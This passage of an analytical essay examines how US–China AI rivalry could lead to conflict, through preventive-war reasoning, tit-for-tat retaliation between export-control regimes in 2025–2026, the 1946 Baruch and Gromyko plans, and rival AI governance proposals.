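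RAND's probabilities depend heavily on what leaders believe. The risk is greatest if they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages quickly and permanently. If the technology spreads slowly through economies and armies, the state that is behind has time to catch up, as in the case where p falls by 0.04 a year. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more likely to attack, but keeping it from them is hardly a good policy either. RAND suggests making attacks less effective by using dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres for AI development.

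Fearon's essay challenges this premise, arguing that AGI is very unlikely to let a state destroy a well-protected nuclear arsenal in one blow or block every means of delivering a bomb. Submarines, mobile launchers, decoys and smuggled devices leave the weaker side too many options, and nobody can rehearse such an operation. North Korea's economy is minuscule compared with that of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If a country can fall far behind in AI without becoming conquerable, q barely falls where its survival is at stake, and there is no closing window that would push it to act early. Fearon is less reassuring about Taiwan. The result of a crisis between nuclear powers depends on which side will run the greater risk, and he lists Taiwan among the issues over which that risk could become real.

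Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same collection, replies in effect that a leader who wrongly thinks a rival is about to neutralise his deterrent has the same motive to attack as one who is right. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a case of strategic desperation and thinks Chinese leaders who faced a decisive loss in the race might feel something similar. But he also thinks China might be content to let the Americans get there first, steal or copy the results, and put them to use faster. In that case, an attack would only damage what China hoped to exploit.

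Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They doubt that the United States or China would go to war over the other's apparently harmless research, particularly while officials think of superintelligence as science fiction and strikes might not even end the programme. But if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They also expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. This second danger is more plausible than the first because it does not depend on anyone believing in superintelligence. The two countries might already fight over Taiwan, and fear about chips could influence a decision leaders were making for other reasons.

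The proposed remedies address different parts of the calculation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry and defences resilient enough to survive the transition to AGI, whoever leads. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the threat of sabotage to discourage any state from trying to dominate. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, propose that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. That addresses the fear directly, but other states could have good reason to reject a promise about how a state will use strength it does not yet have.

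## Retaliation between rival export-control systems

Before 2025, American chip controls applied to companies around the world, while China mostly protested or limited its own exports of a few minerals. China has since built a similar system, and the two governments have used their controls against each other in several rounds. Each round gave one side a grievance that could justify the next, so the exchange is a good test of whether a dispute over rules can sustain itself.

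### The spring of 2025

The first round of 2025 began on 2 April, when the United States announced a 34% tariff on Chinese goods. China matched it two days later. The United States then added another 91 percentage points in two steps, and China matched both increases. China also began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets inside electric motors and missiles. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths.

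*Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, an essay by the Beijing trade professor Cui Fan that Geopolitechs published in translation, chronicles both sides' moves from April to October. Cui sits on an expert group of China's commerce ministry and argues Beijing's case throughout. On 12 May the two governments agreed in Geneva to cancel the extra 91 percentage points of tariffs and to suspend 24 of the original 34 for 90 days. The next day the US Commerce Department warned that using the Chinese company Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would break American export law. After Beijing protested, the department softened its press release but left the guidance unchanged.

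Later in May the United States restricted sales to China of ethane, chip-design software and aircraft technology. Foreign media reported that the aim was to make China release rare earths faster. By then Ford had shut a Chicago plant for a week because it had run out of magnets. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping spoke by phone on 5 June. In London a few days later, China agreed to process licence applications and the United States agreed to lift the new restrictions.

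This round ended because each side had cut off something the other couldn't quickly replace. Cui thinks it was probably the first time Washington had bargained over its export controls, which it had always treated as non-negotiable security matters. Both governments may have learned from the bargain that controls are worth having because they can be traded away later.

### The affiliates rule and China's reply

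On 12 September, two days before more talks in Madrid, the United States added 23 Chinese companies to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. The next day, China opened two investigations into American chip sales and chip policy. Both sides then made further listings.

Then, on 29 September, the Commerce Department issued the affiliates rule, or 50 percent rule, which extended the restrictions to any company in which listed organisations together owned at least half. A company owned 30% by one listed firm and 25% by another was covered, even if nobody had accused it of anything. The department said the rule closed a loophole that had let listed firms buy through subsidiaries. Cui says the number of restricted Chinese companies rose from just over 1,100 to many thousands, and that some American firms stopped trading because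 they couldn't tell who owned their partners.

Beijing replied on 9 October with seven announcements. Most either added goods to China's control list, including more rare earths, lithium batteries and very hard industrial materials, or put American firms on a blacklist. Announcement 61 alarmed Washington because it applied outside China.

An extraterritorial export control still applies after goods leave the country that made the rule, but it needs some link to that country, such as the parts or materials in a product. American law generally covers a foreign product if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, or 10% for a few embargoed destinations. According to the law firm Jones Day's summary, *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items*, China's Announcement 61 set the threshold at 0.1% for certain magnets and for sputtering targets,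 the blocks of material from which chipmakers deposit thin films. A German company would therefore need China's permission to export a $20 magnet containing two cents' worth of Chinese rare earths. At a 25% threshold, the figure would be five dollars.

A state can also claim control over a foreign product because it was made with that state's technology. The United States does this under a rule that goes back to 1959, which lets it forbid a Taiwanese factory to make certain chips for Huawei, even though the chips never enter the United States. In Announcement 61, China claimed the same control over magnets made anywhere with Chinese mining, refining or manufacturing technology. It also set a general rule of refusing licences to foreign military users and to companies at least half owned by an organisation on its control list. China had written the legal basis for these controls in 2024, in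 Article 49 of its regulations on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), but had not yet made clear how it would use it.

The United States and China enforce their export controls abroad by threatening to cut off companies that disobey, since neither can inspect foreign factories at will. The threat works only to the extent that other countries need the goods. China could copy the American rules effectively because so few companies elsewhere make rare-earth magnets without Chinese materials or know-how.

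Under Announcement 61, China would review licence applications case by case if the rare earths were for AI with potential military uses or for making logic chips of the 14-nanometre generation or newer, which include all the leading AI chips.

The two governments described these rules in similar terms. Washington said it was protecting national security, and China's commerce ministry said that foreigners had been passing Chinese rare earths to military users. Cui calls the Chinese measures reciprocal and cites Triolo, who found that the United States had taken most of the same steps years earlier. "Reciprocal" fairly describes the legal design, but the 0.1% threshold was far stricter than the usual American one, and the magnets go into cars and weapons in many countries that had no part in the dispute. Other governments therefore had reason to see China's response as much larger than the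 rule that prompted it.

### Nexperia

The affiliates rule had consequences in the Netherlands within a day. Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use by the hundred in every vehicle. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the new rule would restrict Nexperia too. On 30 September the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to take the power to block or reverse the company's decisions. An Amsterdam court then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive and gave an administrator control of nearly all the company's shares.

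Cui says the Dutch acted under American pressure and cited the 50 percent rule. The Dutch government denied being pressured and said it acted because serious management failures could have moved vital technology out of Europe. Court papers released in October suggest that both accounts are incomplete. American officials had told the Dutch in June that the chief executive would probably have to go if Nexperia wanted an exemption, but the Dutch also had their own concerns about how he was running the company.

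On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting. Those plants package most of the company's chips, so carmakers on three continents soon warned of shortages, and Honda cut production in North America. China allowed exports for civilian use to resume in November, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. The dispute over who should run the company continued in court.

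This was the furthest the exchange escalated in 2025, because both governments were coercing a particular firm. It also shows how a rule can draw in a country that did not write it. The United States aimed the affiliates rule at Chinese companies, but the sharpest early clash was between China and the Netherlands.

### How one misread move can start a series

Each side saw the other as having acted first. American officials said that China's measures of 9 October had come "out of the blue", while Cui counted about 20 American measures between the Madrid talks and that date.

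Game theorists study this problem with a strategy called tit for tat. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or cheat. A player using tit for tat cooperates at first, then copies the other's last move. Suppose Washington and Beijing both play this way. Washington closes what it regards as an old loophole, and Beijing mistakes this for a new attack and retaliates in the next round. Washington thinks it has done nothing wrong, so it retaliates in the round after that. By then Beijing has gone back to cooperating, so it sees Washington's move as unprovoked. The two sides then take turns retaliating indefinitely, although neither meant to start a conflict.

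They can escape by letting some blows pass. If each side ignores one blow in three, it answers with probability 2/3. After the first mistaken retaliation, the expected number of further ones is

2/3 + (2/3)² + (2/3)³ + … = (2/3) ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 2

If each side ignored only one blow in ten, the expected number would be nine.

More forgiveness would shorten the series further but would also make cheating worthwhile. In the usual version of the game, each player gets 3 points when both cooperate, and one who cheats a cooperator gets 5 while the victim gets nothing. A player who cheats once therefore gains 2 points but loses 3 if punished. If the other side punishes two times in three, the average loss is also 2, so cheating brings no net gain, and if it punishes less often, cheating becomes worthwhile.

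The model includes the number of retaliations but not their size. If each retaliation is 20% larger than the one it answers, the expected harm from all the further retaliations is four times that of the first measure, because each term in the sum is 0.8 times the previous one instead of 2/3. If each is 50% larger, the terms don't shrink and the expected harm has no limit, even though the expected number of retaliations is still two. So an exchange that usually ends quickly can still be dangerous if the retaliations grow. They did grow in the autumn of 2025, when an ownership rule led to worldwide controls on magnets, which led to a threat of 100% tariffs.

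Unlike the players in this game, real governments can talk between rounds. They can also choose which hostile acts to count. This matters because the hardest question in practice is often whether a measure is a new hostile act at all. Even a government that is quick to forgive will be drawn into retaliating if it counts twice as many hostile acts as its rival thinks it has committed.

### The truce

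On 10 October 2025, Trump threatened to add a 100% tariff on top of existing tariffs on China from 1 November, impose export controls on critical software, and perhaps cancel a planned meeting with Xi. He carried out none of these threats. Negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur later that month, and the two leaders met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year, and China suspended its 9 October controls for the same period.

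Both sides had strong economic reasons to stop retaliating. American manufacturers had already run short of magnets once that year, and Chinese exporters faced tariffs that would have closed much of the American market. But this dependence on each other's trade was also what allowed each government to hurt the other. If the dependence falls, both governments will lose some of that power and some of their reason to settle. The United States is trying to build a rare-earth industry and China a chip industry, so the incentive to reach a truce may well be weaker in a few years than it was in Busan.

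On 23 September 2026, as Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit, the American treasury secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would run until 10 January 2027 instead of expiring in November, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Bessent said that China was buying the soybeans it had promised but falling short on other farm goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the affiliates rule on hold until 10 January as well.

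China agreed to keep more measures on hold than the United States did. The Express Tribune's *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026), a Reuters report, lists a 24% tariff, export controls on certain critical minerals, penalties on 27 American firms, special port fees on American-linked ships and an investigation into shipping. According to the report, tariffs are a likely source of trouble. American courts struck down the emergency tariffs of 2025, Washington has said it will replace them under a different law, and Beijing says it will adjust its own tariffs in response.

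A truce of this kind suspends particular measures but leaves both legal systems intact. Either government could bring its rule back within days, and a two-month extension gives companies little reason to rely on the truce. It also doesn't prevent new controls on anything it leaves out.

### New controls during the truce

Some later changes loosened US controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. This allowed Nvidia to apply to sell its H200, a stronger chip than any it could sell there before.

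The retaliation resumed in June over military suppliers. The United States added companies to its list of those it considers part of China's military industry, and on 22 June China put ten American companies on its export control list. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) reports that neither Chinese exporters nor foreigners may supply them with Chinese dual-use goods. Several of the ten make drones or military equipment. Two others, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are trying to end US dependence on Chinese rare earths. China's commerce ministry cited national security and non-proliferation but also said it was responding to the American list.

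A larger package followed on 5 August. China tightened controls on drone parts bound for the United States, opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers, stopped American certification bodies from carrying out some factory inspections, and penalised seven American organisations. Xinhua's *China rolls out countermeasures against U.S. restrictive measures* (2026) attributes the package to recent measures by the American telecommunications regulator and the Department of Homeland Security. Six of the seven penalised organisations had helped with American sanctions over Xinjiang, the region where Washington accuses China of using forced labour. The commerce ministry described the package as "overall restrained", according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026), and threatened more countermeasures if the United States went further.

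None of the American measures behind the August package concerned AI chips. The two governments were also quarrelling over telecoms equipment, forced labour and drones, and would probably have gone on retaliating even without a dispute over AI. This fits the view that rule disputes are symptoms of conflict better than the view that they are independent causes of it.

AI came back into the exchange on 16 October, when China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Chinese companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but could still serve foreign users through an app or website. The draft leaves out technology already published in papers or open-source releases. The ministry said that its aims included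 preventing misuse, and that most AI technology could still leave the country freely. Exporters of the listed technologies must meanwhile register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The ministry did not present the draft as an answer to any American measure, so it is one of the rules in dispute but not yet a step in the escalation. The two systems again moved differently, as a month later the United States formally dropped its own control on the weights of AI models, the trained numbers that determine how a model behaves. It had adopted that control in January 2025 and never enforced it.

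It did so in a rule of 16 November that also restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting abroad. Suppliers now need a licence to provide chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

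In its 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the American export-control system. It justifies the rule on the grounds that China and other rivals could use remotely accessed computing power to train models for cyber-espionage or weapons development, and calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

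The timing also had a domestic reason. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill on remote access. ABC News reports that the rule came days after Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive amid scrutiny of ties to a Chinese executive. That executive had led a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

Beijing did not accept that the rule merely extended an old one. On 17 November the commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed, and that China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*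 (2026). China had claimed the same kind of jurisdiction a year earlier in Announcement 61, which the truce has suspended but not repealed.

Beijing does not appear to have carried out the threat by early December. On 19 November, the day the rule took effect, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and both spoke of keeping relations stable. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the meeting as friendly but says it left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

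The wording of the threat is a poor guide to what China will do. In May 2025 the commerce ministry promised firm measures over the Huawei guidance, and Cui records no separate countermeasure before the London talks. After the affiliates rule, the ministry promised all necessary measures, and China took countermeasures within ten days. China also has reasons to wait. The truce expires on 10 January, public comment on the American rule closes on 19 January, and existing data centres have until mid-February to get their licences. Reinstating the mineral controls would be a stronger reply in January than in November, and until then the possibility gives Beijing something to bargain with. Slower licensing would be harder to detect than any announced measure.

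### Where the exchange stands on the ladder

A threat stays on the first step until a government carries it out. Blacklisting named companies counts as coercion of firms, though usually a mild form.

| Date | Measure | Stated reason | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Matching American and Chinese tariffs | Unfair trade; retaliation | Economic retaliation |
| 29 September 2025 | American affiliates rule | Closing a loophole | The rule in dispute |
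| 30 September 2025 | Dutch control over Nexperia's decisions | Bad management, loss of technology | Coercion of firms |
| 4 October 2025 | Chinese ban on exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants | National security | Coercion of firms |
| 9 October 2025 | Chinese controls on rare earths; 14 organisations blacklisted | Military use of Chinese materials | Economic retaliation, coercion of firms |
| 10 October 2025 | American threat of 100% tariffs | The rare-earth controls | Protest |
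| 22 June 2026 | Chinese controls on ten American firms | American list of military companies | Coercion of firms |
| 5 August 2026 | Chinese drone controls, investigation and penalties | American telecoms and Xinjiang measures | Economic retaliation, coercion of firms |
| 16 October 2026 | Chinese draft controls on 23 AI technologies | Preventing misuse | A new rule |
| 16 November 2026 | American remote-access rule | Military and cyber uses of AI | The rule in dispute |
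| 17 November 2026 | Chinese threat of countermeasures | Breach of the leaders' agreement | Protest |

The exchange has moved up to the third step and back down several times without reaching the fourth. The countermeasures the two governments announced were all economic or administrative, and neither government threatened force over an export control.

The American and Chinese armed forces were active during the same period, but the timing mostly doesn't fit the theory that rule disputes drive military ones. On 13 August 2025, just after the two countries had extended their tariff truce, an American destroyer sailed near Scarborough Shoal in the South China Sea, where two Chinese government ships had collided two days earlier while chasing a Philippine vessel. China's large exercises around Taiwan at the end of December came two months after the Busan meeting and followed an American arms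 sale to the island. The event whose timing fits best is Trump's announcement, shortly before he met Xi in Busan, that the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons. He gave other countries' testing programmes as the reason, and the two leaders concluded the truce that day anyway.

Of these controls, those on rare earths are the most likely to lead to a military dispute, because armed forces need rare earths for weapons. Refusing to supply foreign militaries, China's default under Announcement 61, would slowly weaken an army and make its government fear shortages, as Japan's leaders did with oil. The United States is much less desperate than Japan was, because it has stockpiles, some mines of its own and allies that could build more. It would have more reason for alarm if China imposed such a ban during a crisis over something else, because American commanders might see it as preparation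 for war.

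## Why rival governance proposals are read as manoeuvres

States usually present their governance proposals as ways to reduce a shared danger, but rivals often suspect a manoeuvre. The best-known case is the 1946 attempt to put atomic energy under international control, when the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a plan that the other had good reason to refuse.

### The Baruch and Gromyko plans

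In December 1945, when only the United States had the bomb, Stalin agreed to the creation of a United Nations commission on atomic energy. By the following March, consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had written a plan for the State Department. They proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants among several countries so that no country would gain an advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

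Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the commission, presented a harder version on 14 June 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI. In their account, Baruch's plan would have left mining to private industry, ended the Security Council veto on atomic matters and threatened violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. It would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would have given up its bombs only near the end.

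Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and, within three months of the treaty taking effect, destroy any they had, which in practice meant the American ones. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of scientific information and monitor compliance.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
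| First step | Survey of Soviet resources | Ban on atomic weapons and destruction of existing ones |
| Later steps | International control of dangerous plants, then disposal of American bombs | Exchange of information and monitoring |
| Punishment | Swift and international, with no veto | Under each state's own laws, with the veto kept |
| If the process collapsed after the first step | The United States still has its bombs and knows more about Soviet resources | The United States has no bombs and knows little about Soviet work on one |

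Under either plan, the side that hadn't written it would take the first big risk. Baruch's plan began with a survey, and if Washington had walked out afterwards, the Soviet Union couldn't have taken back the information. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building one, which it was. An American plan of December 1945 had let later stages begin before earlier ones were complete, so both sides might have given something up at the same time, but Baruch insisted that the survey come first.

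He fought hardest over the veto, which was probably worthless. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, and other states could make that threat without a vote.

At the end of December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan failed because no system of control could work without Soviet consent. The United States and the Soviet Union had both continued their bomb programmes during the talks, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

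The suspicions on both sides were largely justified. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda. Soviet officials also wanted good publicity, and hoped to learn about the American programme. Oppenheimer's group seems to have sincerely believed that its plan could work, but Soviet leaders could only judge the version that Baruch had changed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a study that concluded Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks had more than enough reasons to fail, including conflicting interests around the world. They warn that historians know much less about Soviet thinking than about American thinking.

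### The same plan from a different author

People tend to think less of a proposal once they learn that an opponent made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger describe the classic demonstration in *Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (1991). In 1986 researchers asked American pedestrians about a plan by the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev to halve long-range nuclear weapons immediately and then keep cutting for about fifteen years, until few or none remained. They told some people that the plan was President Reagan's, others that it came from unnamed analysts, and others that it was Gorbachev's. In the Reagan group, 90% considered it even-handed or favourable to the United States, compared with 80% in the analysts group and 44% in the Gorbachev group.

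Ross and Stillinger also discuss Stanford students who wanted the university to sell its investments linked to South Africa. The students thought less of a compromise when they believed the university was about to adopt it. So a proposal may lose some appeal simply because the other side is willing to offer it.

Ifat Maoz and colleagues found the same effect during an ongoing conflict (*Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, 2002). They showed Jewish Israelis a peace plan that the Israeli government had written. Those who thought it was Palestinian rated it lower than those who knew it was Israeli.

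Some of this suspicion is reasonable, because someone who can't work out all the consequences of a plan can assume that an opponent's plan serves the opponent. The effect may be smaller among diplomats than among pedestrians, who have only a few minutes to judge a proposal, while a foreign ministry can study a text for months. But diplomats also have longer memories of being misled by the other side.

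### What an offer reveals

A proposal can lower trust even if the other side reasons perfectly. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington sincerely wants to reduce some danger, and a 70% chance that it is manoeuvring for advantage. Washington then proposes a treaty. Beijing's new estimate that Washington is sincere should be

s × a ÷ (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

where s is the old estimate, a is the chance that a sincere government would make this proposal, and b is the chance that a manoeuvring one would. If a and b are equal, the proposal reveals nothing and the estimate stays at 30%. But a proposal that costs nothing and brings good publicity may appeal more to the manoeuvring government. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.9, the estimate falls to 22%.

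If b were only 0.1, the estimate would rise to 72%. The way to lower b is to make the offer require a large sacrifice. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to a sincere government, which wants the danger reduced, but only 4 to a manoeuvring one, which just wants the publicity. Only the sincere government would make an offer that meant giving up 6.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A government can sink costs, accepting a loss at once whatever happens later, or it can tie its hands, so that it will suffer if it breaks its word. He was writing about threats, but the same logic applies to reassurance. Destroying a weapon sinks a cost, while passing a law that would be embarrassing to repeal ties a government's hands.

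In August 1985, Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. American officials dismissed this as propaganda, because the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and could easily pause. He kept the pause going for a year and a half, which made it a bigger sacrifice than it first looked. His concessions in a treaty of December 1987 were much harder to dismiss, because he accepted American inspectors on Soviet soil and agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

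Some offers that would demonstrate good faith are dangerous even for a sincere government. In 1946 an honest Soviet leader might still have refused Baruch's survey, because it would have revealed to a nuclear-armed rival how far behind his country was. A sincere government today could refuse to let foreigners inspect its AI laboratories for the same reason.

### The rival proposals for AI

The United States and China published rival AI plans three days apart in July 2025. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration promised to cut regulation, export American chips and models to allies, and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, launched at a conference in Shanghai, favoured shared standards, a central role for the United Nations and help for poorer countries. Graham Brookie, a contributor to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between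 the lines*, thinks the timing was no coincidence.

Each plan served the interests of the country that proposed it. The United States leads in AI and has little to gain from international limits. American controls cut China off from the best chips, so China would benefit from a principle of equal access. Critics on each side have noticed that the other's plan serves its own interests. Writing in a Chinese state newspaper, the Russian academics Khodachek and Leksyutina (2026), in *Conflicting views*, describe American policy as "strategic consolidation" that keeps advanced AI within alliances, and Chinese policy as inclusive. Wong and Fedasiuk give nearly the reverse account, describing a Chinese diplomatic offensive. Davutoğlu, in *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, argues that both governments want control, legitimacy and influence.

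Neither plan binds other countries. An analysis in Just Security, an American journal of law and policy, found that the two plans were converging on three core aspects of AI policy, so the dispute may be more about who writes the rules than what they should contain.

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters in the city, at the same Shanghai conference. The United States did not sign the founding agreement. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among the founders and reports that the UN secretary-general attended the signing.

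The nearest American counterpart is Pax Silica, a coalition launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) puts its membership at 24 after a Washington summit in June. Kazakhstan, one of the new members, also signed up to the Chinese organisation three weeks later, so at least one government does not regard the two as opposing camps.

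Neither country controls the United Nations, but the United States distrusts it too. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio warns that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The following week, governments met in Geneva for the first session of a global dialogue on AI, and the United States sent only working-level officials. The next session will be in New York in May 2027, and the dialogue has no mandate to meet after that.

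Brookings also mentions a division between governments and other groups, which has little to do with the United States and China. In consultations before the Geneva session, governments put help with building their own AI capacity first, while nearly every other group put safety first. This gives China an advantage in winning support, since its proposals promise such help.

Britain hopes to do better as a go-between. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that the prime minister was presenting his country as an honest broker in September. On 30 November he put forward a Manchester Compact for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among its aims. The compact is still a proposal,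 and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that it needs both the United States and China on board. China should find the language on human control easy to accept, but the independent checks will be harder to sell to Washington. The News International's *US pushes 'hands-off' AI regulation at G20 amid China rivalry* (2026) reports that the United States was set to press for a hands-off approach at a G20 meeting in September.

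Trump and Xi both spoke about AI on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Trump vowed to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026), but IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "robust regulation". The first phrase is an objection to foreigners making the rules, and the second to strict rules from anyone. Britain might address the first objection by leaving enforcement to national governments, but not the second.

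*APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that Xi urged the other leaders to keep trade and technology open. An American official could easily take that as a complaint about chip controls. When he met Trump, Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). According to the Chinese foreign ministry's record, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", his name for AI, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the record describes no mechanism. The American account adds that both leaders want humans involved in any military decision made with AI. Neither government has explained how that would work, according to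 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

These proposals and statements have cost their sponsors very little, so by the reasoning above a rival has learned very little from them.

| Proposal | Cost to its sponsor so far | A step that would be harder to fake |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Action Plan | None, since it promotes American exports | Letting a neutral body test American frontier models |
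| Chinese Global AI Governance Action Plan | None abroad | Letting foreign experts test Chinese frontier models before release |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Some money and effort, repaid in influence | Binding Chinese developers to rules that other members could pass against China's wishes |
| UN panel and dialogue | Little for any government | Promising in advance to act on certain findings |
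| Manchester Compact | None yet | Imposing the same duties on AI companies in Britain first |
| Trump and Xi's remarks on human control | None | A joint written text with an agreed way of checking it |

### Delay or danger

So far the rival proposals have not led past the first step of the ladder. The United States has voted against the UN panel and stayed out of the Chinese organisation, and each side's supporters have criticised the other in articles. Relations between Trump and Xi improved over the same period. Shenzhen was their third meeting of 2026, and Ng reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. That friendliness may not last, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that competing governance plans were pushing the two countries towards a crisis.

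US-Soviet hostility also predated the Baruch Plan. Before Baruch spoke, the Soviet Union had missed a deadline to leave Iran, a Soviet spy ring had come to light and Winston Churchill had given his "Iron Curtain" speech. The failure of the talks looks like a symptom of the rivalry, though it did leave the arms race without limits. The number of atomic bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. The quarrel over which step came first can't fairly be blamed for all of that growth, since the talks would probably have failed anyway.

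Delay could be more harmful with AI because it changes faster than governments negotiate. The UN panel warns that it may be too late to act on a risk by the time the evidence is clear.

Proposals that require little sacrifice could also make later, sincere ones harder to believe. Suppose Washington makes three proposals of the publicity-seeking kind, each of which a sincere government would make with probability 0.6 and a manoeuvring one with probability 0.9. Beijing's estimate that Washington is sincere falls from 30% to 22%, then 16%, then 11%. If Washington then makes the offer requiring a large sacrifice, the estimate rises only to 43%, whereas the same offer would have raised it to 72% at the start. The loss of trust is smaller if Beijing counts the three proposals as one campaign. Lost trust would matter most in a crisis over something else, when one government needed the other to believe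 a reassurance. Rival proposals could plausibly raise the risk of war this way, but the effect is indirect and nobody has measured it.

Pax Silica deserves more attention than the arguments over principles because it affects trade. The State Department is funding a system to speed up shipments of chips and critical minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. If the system spreads to the other members and slows outsiders' goods or reduces their sales, the coalition will start to resemble the trade blocs whose members had more militarized disputes with the countries they left out.

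## Split standards and the history of internet governance

A government loses more by rejecting a rival's technical standard than by rejecting the rival's plan for governing AI. So both sides usually want a common standard but disagree over whose to adopt. Since 2000, the United States and its allies have had such disputes with China or Russia over wireless security, mobile networks, the internet and the law on cyberattacks.

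### Whose standard

Suppose the United States has developed standard A and China standard B, and each government must choose one. In each cell below, the first number is the United States' payoff and the second is China's.

| | China adopts A | China adopts B |
|---|---|---|
| United States adopts A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| United States adopts B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Each side does better if the other adopts its standard, because its own firms already make compatible products and may own the patents. But the side that switches still gets a payoff of 2, while both get nothing if their standards differ.

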